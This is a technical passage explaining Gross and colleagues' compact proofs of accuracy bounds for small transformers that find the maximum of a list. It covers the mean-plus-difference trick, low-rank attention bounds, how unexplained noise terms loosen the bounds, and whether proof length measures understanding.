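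| 3 | 4 | 0 to 46 | 3 × 47² = 6,627 |
| Total | | | 6,772 of 7,651 |

The gap requirement also applies to the query token. With the same gaps and a query token of 48, the proof counts only [50, 50, 50, 48] and leaves out the other 7,650 lists, including those where 50 is far above every smaller token except the query token.

The paper's pseudocode raises *m* − *g* to a power, but the number of allowed values is *m* − *g* + 1, so in this example it would use 47 and 46 instead of 48 and 47. This mistake can only lower the bound, so the bound remains valid. If the code that produced the results does the same, the bound drops a lot for long lists. Even with a gap of one everywhere, a proof for lists of 20 numbers could then reach only about 0.74.

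The theorem behind the proof holds for every gap table, so it doesn't matter how researchers obtain the gaps. The test fails if a gap is too small, and the proof excludes more lists than necessary if a gap is too large. Gross and colleagues note that the most obvious way to find the best gaps takes longer than running the model on every list, although they expect it would be easy to speed up. The proof itself only has to store the table and check it.

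They also found that the seed-123 model typically needs gaps between 1 and 5 to answer correctly. A proof that relies on these gaps excludes about 6.9% of all lists. This is close to the smallest loss one could expect, because requiring a gap of 2 for every group would exclude the 6.1% of lists in which some number is exactly one below the maximum. A proof with no other losses would therefore give an accuracy bound of about 0.93. The actual quadratic proofs give much lower bounds, so most of their loss must come from the test itself.

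### Bounding each part of the model separately

To avoid comparing three tokens, the test finds a worst case for each part of the model and adds them up. It passes a group if

$$D_q + W_m - A\,L_m + (1-A)\,H < 0 .$$

Each term involves at most two tokens:

- $D_q$ is the difference between the highest and lowest entries in row *q* of the direct path.
- $W_m$ is the worst position correction to copying when the maximum is *m*.
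- $L_m$ is the lead of *m* over its closest rival in row *m* of the copying table.
- $H$ is the widest spread between the highest and lowest entries in any row of the copying table that belongs to an allowed smaller token.
- $A$ is the least attention that the copies of the maximum can receive, given the recorded highest score among tokens up to *m* − *g*.

The sum is the largest possible push toward a wrong answer, so a negative sum proves that the model answers every list in the group correctly.

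To see how the gap enters, take the average slope of 1.236, a lead of 12 points, a spread of 70 and a direct path of 8, and ignore position. The lead and the direct path are round numbers chosen for illustration. The spread is near the upper end for the seed-123 model, whose rows have spreads of about 32 to 72 points. For lists of four, the test then gives these results:

| Gap | One smaller token | Two smaller tokens | Three smaller tokens |
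|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.2 | +14.5 | +34.2 |
| 2 | −1.8 | +2.4 | +12.6 |
| 3 | −3.3 | −2.0 | +1.6 |
| 4 | −3.8 | −3.4 | −2.3 |

The smallest gaps that pass are 2, 3 and 4, the ones in the earlier example. Many positive entries are false alarms, because the test adds together worst cases that can't occur at the same time. A positive entry therefore doesn't show that the model gets any list wrong.

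For instance, the test may combine the spread of token 2's row, which is the widest, with the attention paid to token 58, which draws the most attention away from 62. As in the cubic proof, the worst wrong answer may also differ between the direct path and the copying table. Using $D_q$ even means assuming that the direct path gives the right answer its lowest score.

### The mean-plus-difference trick

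Gross and colleagues recover much of this loss with a trick they call "mean+diff". It applies when two quantities share one variable and one of the quantities hardly changes with its other variable. Let $f(q,a)$ be the direct path's push toward the wrong answer *a* when the query token is *q*, and let $h(a,m)$ be the copying table's push toward *a* when the maximum is *m*. The proof needs an upper limit on their sum, but computing the sum for every *q*, *a* and *m* would take too much computation.

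Bounding the two separately gives

$$\max_{q,a,m}\big[f(q,a)+h(a,m)\big] \le \max_{q,a} f(q,a) + \max_{a,m} h(a,m) .$$

The right side can use one answer for *f* and a different answer for *h*. The trick first averages *f* over the query tokens. Writing $\bar f(a)$ for this average, we get

$$\max_{q,a,m}\big[f(q,a)+h(a,m)\big] \le \max_{a,m}\big[\bar f(a)+h(a,m)\big] + \max_{q,a}\big[f(q,a)-\bar f(a)\big] .$$

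The inequality holds because *f* is its average plus its difference from the average, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Each maximum on the right involves only two tokens. The first maximum uses the same answer for the average direct path and the copying table, so only the small differences can come from a different answer.

Here is an example with a maximum of 50, two query tokens and two wrong answers:

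| | Answer 51 | Answer 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, query token 10 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Direct path, query token 30 | 3.4 | −3.0 |
| Average direct path | 3.2 | −2.0 |
| Copying table | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| True total, query token 10 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| True total, query token 30 | −2.6 | −4.0 |

All four totals are negative, so the model is right, and the worst total is −2.0. Separate bounding adds 3.4 (for answer 51) to −1.0 (for answer 49) and gets +2.4, which is positive and so fails to prove that the model is right. With the trick, the average plus the copying table is −2.8 for answer 51 and −3.0 for answer 49. The largest difference from the average is 1.0, for query token 10 and answer 49. The limit is therefore −2.8 + 1.0 = −1.8, which is close to the true −2.0 and still negative, so it proves that the model is right.

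The limit is too high by at most twice the largest difference between *f* and its average. If *f* changes a lot with the query token, the trick can do worse than separate bounding, but the result is still valid. The inequality also holds with any other summary in place of the average, such as the leading term of a singular value decomposition.

In the maximum-finding model, the trick works because the direct path and the attention scores change little with the query token. Gross and colleagues therefore average the direct path over query tokens, and do the same for the maximum's share of attention. They also use one value of *H* for all query tokens, based on the smallest gap any of them has, so that the averaged part doesn't depend on the query token.

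### Replacing the attention table with its leading term

The basic quadratic proof still computes the whole attention table, which means multiplying its component matrices together to get all 4,096 entries. The leading term of the table's singular value decomposition takes less computation, and it contains nearly everything the proof needs. With $u_q$ for the query side, $v_t$ for the key side and $\varepsilon_q$ for a limit on the effect of everything else in row *q*, the maximum's advantage over a smaller token *t* satisfies

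$$\text{EQKE}[q,m]-\text{EQKE}[q,t] \;\ge\; \sigma_1 u_q\,(v_m-v_t) - \varepsilon_q .$$

The ordering now comes from a single list of 64 numbers, $v_0$ to $v_{63}$, and the query token only stretches or shrinks the differences between them. Gross and colleagues say the limit on proof length is finally tight enough here for the proof to contain something like an account of how the model attends to the maximum, which is that it pays more attention to larger tokens in general. $v$ is nearly a straight line and $u$ is nearly constant, but the proof doesn't require either.

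Each 1.24 points of error in the scaled score cancel the effect of one step between tokens, so the proof needs the smaller tokens to be about one further below the maximum. The replacement is therefore useful only if the proof can show that $\varepsilon_q$ is small without computing the full table. Much of the variety among the 100 proofs comes from how they try to do this.

The direct path allows a similar shortcut. The proof can compute a simple part of it exactly and bound the rest loosely, because even a bound several times too high may still be small compared with the copying table's lead.

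### One hundred combinations and their bounds

A quadratic proof has to make three choices, and Gross and colleagues tried every combination:

- There are five treatments of the direct path. Two compute the full table, and three avoid doing so.
- There are ten treatments of the attention error. Two compute it in full, five do part of the multiplication, and three need a number of steps proportional only to the number of weights.
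- The last step, which combines attention with the other parts, either uses the mean-plus-difference trick or doesn't.

This makes 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 proofs, or 102 with the exhaustive and cubic ones. Some are included only for comparison. For example, one treatment of the direct path applies the worst difference in any row to every row, which can never be better than using each row's own worst difference.

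The table gives the main bounds for lists of four numbers, averaged over the 151 models. The December column comes from the last version of the paper. The June column has the higher figures the team first published.

| Proof | Bound, December 2024 | Bound, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.953 | 0.985 |
| Basic quadratic | 0.702 | 0.832 |
| Basic quadratic without the mean-plus-difference trick | 0.349 | 0.758 |
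| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 0.806 |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 0.662 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 0.610 | 0.627 |
| Cheapest treatment of attention | 0.316 | 0.407 |
| Cheapest treatment of attention, with low-rank direct path | 0.283 | 0.303 |

In the December figures, the mean-plus-difference trick doubles the bound. Replacing the attention table with its leading term lowers the bound by less than 3 points, as expected for a table that is nearly rank one. The shortcut for the direct path lowers it by 7 points, even though that path matters far less to the model. The treatment of attention that takes the least compute cuts the bound by more than half. It describes the same nearly rank-one pattern, but it limits the small terms outside that pattern less tightly.

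Some combinations prove almost nothing. When the proof uses only singular values for the direct path, the bound is 3.38 × 10⁻⁶, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are almost certainly lists of four identical numbers, such as [40, 40, 40, 40], which the proof checks with a separate, exact test. There are 64 such lists, and a typical model reliably copies about 57 of the 64 tokens.

The basic quadratic proof takes about 2²¹ operations, 16 times fewer than the cubic proof. The variants meant to reduce computation further hardly do so, and with or without them, the estimates for lists of four are between 2²¹ and 2²². Avoiding the full attention table replaces a step proportional to 64² × 32 with one proportional to 64 × 32². This only halves the step, and the extra work of bounding the error can cancel the reduction. It would help in a model whose vocabulary is much larger than its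 width.

Gross and colleagues sketch some ways to recover lists with close runners-up but haven't implemented them. One is to record each token's worst effect separately for tokens inside and outside the gap, instead of using one worst row for all tokens. Another is to sort the query tokens by how steeply they make attention rise. If the model passes with one query token, it should also pass with every query token that separates large numbers from small ones more strongly, so one test could cover many query tokens.

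### Bounds for longer lists

The basic quadratic proof also works for longer lists and a larger vocabulary. To compare the results, we convert each proved bound into the single gap that, applied to every group, would leave the same share of lists. For a vocabulary of *v* tokens, the share of lists whose smaller tokens are all at least *g* below the maximum is almost exactly $((v+1-g)/v)^K$. Setting this share equal to the proved bound and solving for *g* gives the last column.

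| Numbers in the list | Vocabulary | Basic quadratic bound | Without the mean-plus-difference trick | Equivalent uniform gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.702 | 0.349 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.705 | 0.405 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.674 | 0.539 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.561 | 0.486 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.622 | 0.390 | 6.9 |

The equivalent gap differs from the average entry of the gap table because some groups fail altogether. It would be about one lower if the code counts values as the pseudocode does, but the trend would still be clear. If the gap had stayed at 6.4, the bound for lists of 20 would be only 0.17. Models trained on longer lists must therefore separate neighboring tokens better, which agrees with the cubic proof's evidence that their attention scores rise more steeply. The mean-plus-difference trick adds 35 points to the bound for lists of four but only 7.5 for lists of 20.

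With 128 tokens, the equivalent gap is twice as large as with 64, so it covers about the same fraction of the vocabulary. This is what would happen if twice as many numbers shared the same range of scores.

The basic quadratic proof saves more operations as the vocabulary grows. For lists of ten, doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 tokens raises the estimated length of the cubic proof from 2²⁸ to 2³¹ operations, but raises that of the quadratic proof only from 2²³ to 2²⁴. With 128 tokens, the quadratic proof is about 128 times shorter.

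### Why the published bounds fell

The June 2024 figures are higher for every proof in the table, even though the models' average accuracy is the same. The submission history of the paper by Gross and colleagues lists 14 versions between June 17 and December 24, 2024, without a reason for the change. The bounds seem to have fallen in stages. An intermediate version has the reduced cubic bound of 0.953, but still has 0.820 for the basic quadratic proof, 0.488 without the mean-plus-difference trick and 0.795 with low-rank attention.

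A mistake in the code in the October 2024 slides from the Topos Institute may explain the cubic bound. The code mixes up the attention paid to the query token with the attention paid to the third value. As a result, lists that end in their maximum pass too easily, and other lists are most likely to fail when the query token is just below the maximum. Almost exactly one list in 64 has a query token one below the maximum. Code that failed only these lists would return 0.9844, and the June bound is 0.9845. This close match doesn't prove that the June code had the same mistake, and the team hasn't confirmed it.

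There is no comparable clue for the quadratic proofs. The appendix does show signs of a recalculation. For one proof with low-rank attention, Gross and colleagues give a bound of 0.784 for the seed-123 model and an average of 0.661 ± 0.035 for all models. If both figures came from the same calculation, the seed-123 model would be 3.5 standard deviations above average, although nothing else about it is unusual. They probably updated the average but not the figure for the seed-123 model. The appendix's averages for three other proofs, 0.632, 0.601 and 0.281, are also close to the December bounds of 0.633, 0.610 and 0.283.

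The change affects how much the guarantees can be trusted. If faulty code produced the June bounds, they weren't proved, even though all of them were below the models' true accuracy.

The June estimate of 2⁴⁰ operations for the exhaustive proof looks more plausible than the later estimate of 2⁴⁷. It works out to about 65,000 operations per list, which fits the tens of thousands that the model's formula requires.

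### Why the copying table remains

All 100 proofs compute the copying table in full. This takes a number of steps proportional to the width times the square of the vocabulary size, so the length of the whole proof grows at least that fast, even with shortcuts for the attention table and the direct path. Gross and colleagues think they couldn't avoid the full computation partly because they don't understand how the model copies 64 tokens through only 32 dimensions.

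The shortcuts for the other tables don't work for the copying table, because it is neither close to rank one nor small. The proof must establish that the diagonal entry is the largest in nearly every row, and by how much. An error of a few points can be as large as the typical margin.

The low-rank example from the discussion of the mechanism shows what a shortcut could look like. In a table with the entry $2ta - a^2$ for token *t* and answer *a*, the entries in each row rise up to the diagonal and fall after it. A proof that used this pattern could compare each diagonal entry with only its immediate neighbors, which takes 126 comparisons instead of the 4,032 needed to check every wrong answer in every row. The trained table might have a similar regularity in more dimensions, but no one has found one that would let a proof skip most of the entries.

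Gross and colleagues suggest that a shorter check would need a more sophisticated algorithm involving convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Each of the 64 possible answers corresponds to a point in 32-dimensional space, given by its column of the unembedding matrix, and each attended token corresponds to a direction. The head copies a token correctly if that token's point lies farthest in the token's direction, which is possible only if the point is a corner of the hull. In the example above, the points $(a, -a^2)$ lie on a parabola, so each is a corner, and comparing it with its neighbors is enough to confirm that it lies farthest in its token's direction. In 32 dimensions, a corner can have many neighbors, and finding them may take as much work as computing the table. The last version of the paper described the analysis of this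 approach as still in progress.

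## How small unexplained terms weaken the bounds

A proof can replace the attention table with its leading term only if it also bounds the effect of what the replacement leaves out. Leftover terms, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, are what remains of a weight matrix after subtracting the part that the explanation covers. They have little effect when the model runs. Gross told Filan he thought accuracy even improves when the leading term replaces the full attention table. In a proof, however, these terms can cut the accuracy bound by more than half.

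### Why a proof has to assume the worst

The attention table is a product of four matrices: the embeddings on the query side, $W_Q$, $W_K^T$, and the embeddings on the key side. Gross and colleagues split each embedding matrix into two rank-one parts and a remainder, and split $W_Q$ and $W_K^T$ each into one rank-one part and a remainder. Multiplying everything out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. Thirty-five of them contain a rank-one part and therefore have rank at most one, so a proof can compute them exactly with little work. We call the last one, the product of the four remainders, the attention error.

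Each entry of a matrix product here is a sum of 32 terms, one for each of the model's dimensions. Suppose every term has size 0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.06. If the signs all agree, the total is 0.32, which is √32, or about 5.7, times as large. A proof that uses only the sizes of the terms has to allow for 0.32. Multiplying four matrices takes three rounds of such sums, so the overestimate can grow to a factor of 5.7³, or about 180. Multiplying the matrices would show how the signs combine, but the shortcut is meant to avoid that work.

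### Limits on the attention error

Only differences within a row of the attention table affect the softmax. In the seed-123 model, the largest such difference in the attention error is just under 1.85, and the average over all 151 models is 1.99 ± 0.68. These scores are measured before the division by √32. In the same units, raising a token's value by one raises its score by about 1.236 × √32, or 7. The actual error is therefore only about a quarter of the difference in score between neighboring tokens.

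Gross and colleagues compared several ways to prove a limit on this difference without computing the whole table. In the last column, *v* is the vocabulary size and *d* is the width.

| Method | Proved limit, seed 123 | Limit in steps of token value | Work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 | *v*²*d* |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 | *vd*² |
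| Largest singular values of the four factors | 43 | 6 | *vd*² |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,732 | 390 | *vd* |
| Row-difference inequality | 7.94 | 1.1 | *vd*² |
| Row-difference inequality, two leading components removed from every factor | 5.67 | 0.8 | *vd*² |
| Row-difference inequality without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 | *vd* |

A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere gives the difference between two entries in each row. This vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the largest singular value. For the product of the remainders, the largest singular value is just under 7.6, which gives the limit of 10.7.

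Multiplying the largest singular values of the four factors raises the limit to 43. That figure would be accurate only if each matrix's output pointed exactly in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Nothing suggests that the remainders line up this way, but singular values contain no information about direction, so a proof that uses only them can't rule it out.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes less work to compute than the largest singular value and is never smaller. For each of the four remainders, it is about two and a half to three times as large. The four overestimates multiply, so the limit becomes more than 60 times as high. The resulting limit of 2,732 corresponds to 390 steps of token value, but the vocabulary spans only 63. A proof with this limit couldn't establish that the model attends more to 63 than to 0.

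### The row-difference inequality

The best of these limits come from an inequality that Gross and colleagues call the max row-diff trick. Let *a* be a row of numbers and *B* a matrix. Then any two entries of the product *aB* satisfy

$$(aB)_i-(aB)_j \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k|\,\big(\max_{i'} B_{k,i'}-\min_{j'} B_{k,j'}\big) .$$

To prove it, write the left side as

$$(aB)_i-(aB)_j=\sum_k a_k\,(B_{k,i}-B_{k,j}) .$$

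The absolute value of the difference in brackets is at most the spread of row *k*, which is the row's largest entry minus its smallest. Each term is therefore at most $|a_k|$ times that spread, and adding up the terms gives the inequality.

A two-by-two example shows what the inequality ignores:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\10&3\end{pmatrix} .$$

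The rows of the second matrix have spreads of 2 and 3. The limit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7 for both rows of the first matrix. In the bottom row of the product, the true difference is 10 − 3 = 7, so the limit is exact. In the top row, the minus sign makes the two contributions nearly cancel, so the true difference is only 1.

For the attention error, *B* is the remainder of the key-side embeddings, and the spread of each row measures how much the 64 tokens differ along one of the 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues draw a modest conclusion from this, that once they remove the leading components, any two tokens differ little along each dimension. They still have to multiply the other three remainders to get *a*, and they know of no structure that would let them skip this step and keep a good bound.

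The proof can avoid multiplying all four remainders together by applying the inequality repeatedly. It first finds the 32 spreads, then multiplies them by the absolute values in the next matrix and continues back through the chain, so it only ever multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers. This takes about 4,000 multiplications instead of about 262,000. But each pass discards more signs, which raises the limit to 97.

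### From error limits to accuracy bounds

With a limit of 97, the proof can no longer distinguish between about fourteen neighboring token values. For example, it cannot guarantee that 63 gets more attention than 50, although the weight the model gives to 63 is millions of times larger.

We can check these figures against the accuracy bounds by converting each bound into an equivalent uniform gap, as in the previous section. For lists of four, the gap is 6.4 for the basic quadratic proof, 7.0 with low-rank attention, and 17.0 with the treatment of attention that needs the least computation, which avoids multiplying matrices. The increases of 0.6 and 10.6 are below the 0.8 and 14 steps in the table, as expected, because the table gives the limit for the worst query token, while the proofs can use a separate limit for each token.

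Proofs that limit the attention error with singular values alone have an average accuracy bound of 0.284, compared with 0.675 for low-rank attention. Most of the accuracy that low-rank attention retains therefore depends on the row-difference inequality.

The same leftover terms weaken the bounds less in models for longer lists. Switching to the treatment of attention that takes the least compute raises the equivalent gap by 10.6 for lists of four, 7.7 for lists of five, 3.2 for lists of ten and 1.7 for lists of 20. The models for longer lists probably have steeper attention slopes, so an error of a given size spans fewer token values. Better separation between tokens can therefore help a proof as much as smaller leftover terms.

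### Are the leftover terms random?

The entries of the four remainders have a nearly normal distribution, as random noise would. Gross and colleagues tested whether the entries are also arranged randomly. They randomized the entries 100 times, multiplied the matrices and measured the largest difference within a row. Shuffling the original entries gave 1.31 ± 0.13, and drawing new ones from a normal distribution gave 1.31 ± 0.14. The trained model's value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders have some structure.

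The excess shows in the attention error, whose entries tend to be larger when the query token and the attended token are both large. Gross and colleagues suggest that training allows more error there because larger maxima tend to be further from their runners-up. The runner-up is exactly one below the maximum in 26% of lists with a maximum of 10, but in less than 5% of lists with a maximum of 63. However, lists with a maximum of 63 are so much more common that random training data contains about 40 times as many lists with a maximum of 63 and a runner-up of 62 as lists with a maximum of 10 and a runner-up of 9. This should make training more precise for large tokens, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

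In an online discussion of the work, a reader proposed replacing the supposed noise in the model itself with fresh random noise. Even if no one could prove that the original model was safe, the new model's leftover terms would be random by construction, so one could use probability theory to argue that they are very unlikely to add up to a large error.

The team replied that this was close to causal scrubbing, an existing test of explanations that uses the resampling described earlier. They also had very preliminary evidence from networks that do modular addition, where randomizing the leftover terms seemed to weaken the results about as steeply as worst-case proofs do. If that holds up, leftover terms usually contain something the explanation has missed, rather than harmless noise that the proof fails to handle.

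### The problem in deeper networks

Gross and colleagues conjecture that small unexplained terms will be a serious obstacle to proving bounds for larger models. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a proof would have to assume that they do, and its bound would soon become useless.

Filan objected that multiplying a few matrices takes little work compared with running a model on every input. Gross agreed that this is true even for a language model with 50,000 tokens, but said the difficulty comes from nonlinear steps between the matrices. Without those steps, the matrices can be multiplied once into a single matrix that applies to every input. If each layer also sets negative values to zero, as many MLPs do, the result depends on which values are negative for a given input, and checking every case can take as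 much work as running the model on every input.

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), goes further and argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof must allow for every incidental interaction between a network's parts. It compares the problem to proving that the digits of π are evenly distributed. Nearly everyone expects this to be true because no known pattern would prevent it, but no one can prove it. Gross was less pessimistic in 2025 and told Filan that he hadn't yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. Gross and ARC disagree partly about whether researchers may change the network to make proofs easier.

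### Proposed remedies

One way to change the network is to train it further so that its leftover terms shrink. In March 2025, Gross was advising projects that tried this. Further training can only remove terms that do nothing useful anywhere. Other terms look like noise in one calculation but are essential to another, so training can't simply set them to zero.

For these, Gross suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they barely interfere with one another. The obvious way to confirm this is to compare every pair, which takes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 vectors. If the network instead used vectors from a regular pattern, a general theorem could bound all the overlaps at once.

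Another remedy is to leave the network unchanged and sample the attention error. Filan proposed computing a few of its entries, chosen at random, and using them to estimate the size of the rest. Gross liked the idea but hadn't worked out the details. One difficulty is that several paths through a network share the same matrices, so estimates for different paths may not be independent.

Sampling also can't rule out a rare large entry. If only one of the 4,096 entries is large, a random sample of 64 misses it 98% of the time. This matters little for average accuracy, since a single entry affects only lists that end in one particular token and contain another, which are about 0.07% of all lists. But a guarantee about the worst input would need a stronger method than sampling.

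Gross and colleagues also suggest estimating how leftover terms typically combine, instead of assuming the worst case. ARC favors this approach, which assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out.

### Evidence since 2024

Later work has tested proofs on networks with nonlinear layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. They found that its MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. They then bounded the approximation error using computation proportional to the number of neurons, without running the MLP on every input.

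For the four frequencies that Yip and colleagues' main model uses, the actual error is 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size, while the proved limits are 48% to 70%. A limit below 100% still gives some information about the layer, but these are 11 to 16 times the actual error. The proof assumes that the curve moves away from the top of every rectangle at its steepest slope. In reality, places with too many rectangles often lie next to places with too few, and their errors partly cancel. Understanding the MLP made a short proof possible, but even for a single layer the limits are far above the actual error because Yip and colleagues don't know how to compute this cancellation efficiently.

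The problem also appears in networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rotations of a solid. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) describes an idealized version of such a network and then has to bound how far the trained weights depart from it. Gross told Filan that the techniques for bounding errors in the maximum-finding model carried over unchanged to the group and modular-addition networks. The techniques appear to be general, but they give loose bounds for these networks too.

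Gross at first expected this looseness to make proofs about language models useless. His team was working on proofs based on crosscoders, which are learned dictionaries of features that several layers share. He predicted that error bounds would grow so fast through the network that a complete proof would almost certainly guarantee nothing, unless the dictionary had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples. The team therefore focused on measuring interactions between features. The resulting paper, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, says the main bottleneck for larger models is instead that researchers have to write these proofs by hand.

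Other worst-case methods handle more realistic layers by proving narrower statements. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, present an algorithm that can prove that a given text "overwhelms" a trained transformer, meaning that no short addition to the text changes the output. They tested it on a model with an MLP and layer normalization, but only one layer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, carry guarantees through transformer blocks while keeping some relationships exact, such as attention weights summing to one. Doing so rules out some impossible worst cases, but each guarantee covers only a limited neighborhood of one input.

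Ladner and Althoff found that proved limits for GPT-2 loosen in later layers, though overestimation isn't the only cause. This is the most direct evidence about depth. None of these studies applies the same kind of proof to networks that differ only in their number of layers, which would be a clean test of the conjecture.

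## Whether proof length measures understanding

Gross and colleagues had run their models for lists of four on every possible list, so they already knew how accurate the models were. They wrote 102 proofs to find a way to grade explanations of neural networks, which researchers mostly judge by intuition. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues propose proof length as the metric.

### The compression argument

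A complete record of the model's behavior would contain every step of running it on each of the 16.8 million lists. An explanation should be much shorter. The model's 8,320 weights are a short description, but they don't explain its behavior by themselves, because nobody can tell from them how often the model is right without more computation.

An explanation also has to match the model. "The model returns the largest number" is short, but it is false for about 13,000 lists in an average model. A proof enforces the match by assuming the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't establish. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof needs to check more cases or gives a weaker bound on the model's accuracy.

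If two proofs establish the same bound, the shorter one must rely on more facts about the model. Suppose we want to show that, for one query token, every larger token gets a higher attention score than every smaller one. There are 2,016 pairs of tokens to compare. Someone who has noticed that the scores rise steadily needs to compare only the 63 pairs of neighbors, because the other comparisons follow from those.

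The argument doesn't apply to proofs of different bounds. The proof that accuracy is at least zero is the shortest of all and requires no understanding.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

To test the argument, Gross and colleagues needed a measure of understanding other than proof length. They divide each proof into parts that use an explanation and black boxes, whose values are looked up or computed. A black box with *n* possible inputs that returns *r* numbers has *nr* free values. The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is the total number of free values in its black boxes.

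The exhaustive proof treats the whole model as a black box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 logits per input, which gives 64⁵, or 2³⁰, free values. The cubic proof treats each of the five tables as a black box. Three tables have 4,096 entries and two have 256, for a total of 12,800, or about 2¹⁴.

| Proof | Unexplained dimensionality | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ |
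| Basic quadratic | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention | 2¹² | 2²² |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |

For lists of 20 numbers, the exhaustive proof has 2¹²⁶ free values, but the cubic proof still has about 2¹⁴, because the three large tables don't grow with the list.

Gross and colleagues find that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and they call the correlation suggestive. Some correlation is inevitable, since a proof that looks up 12,800 values takes at least 12,800 steps. The pattern disappears among the shortest proofs. Using a low-rank direct path in addition to low-rank attention should explain more of the model, yet the published count of unexplained dimensions rises from 2¹² to 2¹³. The counts are rounded to powers of two, so the actual increase may be small.

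Most of the reduction in the count comes from knowing the architecture. The formula that splits the model into five tables accounts for the whole drop from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴, and it holds for any weights, including those of an untrained model. Knowing facts about the trained weights, such as that the query side of the attention table is nearly constant, reduces the count by only another factor of two to four. Those facts matter far more to the bound than to the count, because the cubic proof would guarantee almost nothing about an untrained model.

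### Faithful explanations and tighter bounds

Gross and colleagues also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for proofs of the same length. The low-rank proofs assume that the attention table has rank one. This assumption is more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others, and the ratio of the table's first two singular values measures how accurate it is. The ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

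In the proofs that bound the attention error with singular values alone, tightness rises with this ratio. For lists of four numbers, the best-fitting line is

$$\text{tightness} = 0.00020 \times \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2} + 0.44, \qquad R^2 = 0.41 .$$

The value of *R*² means that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. The relation has the same direction in the other settings:

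| Numbers in the list | Vocabulary | Slope of the line | Intercept | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.00020 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.00015 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.000074 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.000098 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.000085 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The effect is small. For lists of four, a model whose ratio is one standard deviation above average gains about 2.6 points of tightness. The relation is even weaker for the other low-rank strategies.

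The published numbers are also inconsistent. A fitted line of this kind passes through the averages of the data, so at a ratio of 620 the average tightness should be about 0.56, but the last version of the paper gives an average bound of 0.284 for proofs that use only singular values for attention. Either the line covers a different selection of proofs or it comes from the higher bounds that the team published before December 2024.

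Even if the line is right, it is only modest evidence for the argument. When the second singular value is larger relative to the first, the leftover terms are larger, and a proof that has to assume the worst about them will naturally give a weaker bound. The result confirms that the bound responds to errors in the explanation, as a useful grade should. But it compares one explanation across many models, and a researcher would more often want to compare several explanations of one model.

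### Why pooling the proofs reverses the relation

When Gross and colleagues plot all their proof strategies together, the relation reverses, and the bounds are lower for proofs that use more understanding. They identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

The groups here are classes of proof with different lengths. Within a class, a more faithful explanation raises the bound. But researchers use greater understanding mainly to write shorter proofs. Even with that understanding, shorter proofs discard more information about a model, unless a short description can reproduce the model exactly.

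The fair comparison is between proofs of about the same length. At the earlier estimate of about 65,000 operations per list, the 2²¹ operations in the basic quadratic proof would be enough to run the model on only 32 lists, but the proof guarantees correct answers on 70% of all lists. Comparing proofs with and without the mean-plus-difference trick is even closer, because the trick uses knowledge of the direct path and the attention scores to double the bound with almost no extra computation.

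Grading a proof therefore takes two numbers, its length and the tightness of its bound, and these don't always show which of two proofs is better. For example, the cubic proof is longer than the basic quadratic proof but gives a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues don't propose a formula for weighing length against tightness.

### Objections to the measure

Unexplained dimensionality depends on how the analyst divides the model. The cubic proof has 12,800 free values, more than the model's 8,320 weights, because the tables are products of smaller matrices and their entries can't all vary independently. An analyst who counted the weights instead would get a lower figure without understanding the model any better. Proof length avoids this problem because it counts arithmetic operations, no matter which parts the analyst labels as black boxes.

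Another weakness of proof length is that it barely reflects some of what the researchers understand. The attention table is the best-explained part of the model, but proofs that use its leading term take about as many operations as those that compute it in full. A larger vocabulary would help only a little. Every quadratic proof still computes the copying table, so even perfect shortcuts for the attention table and the direct path could reduce the work of building the three tables by at most two-thirds. Gross and colleagues would count this in favor of the measure, since the proofs still need a long computation for the part of the model that nobody can explain.

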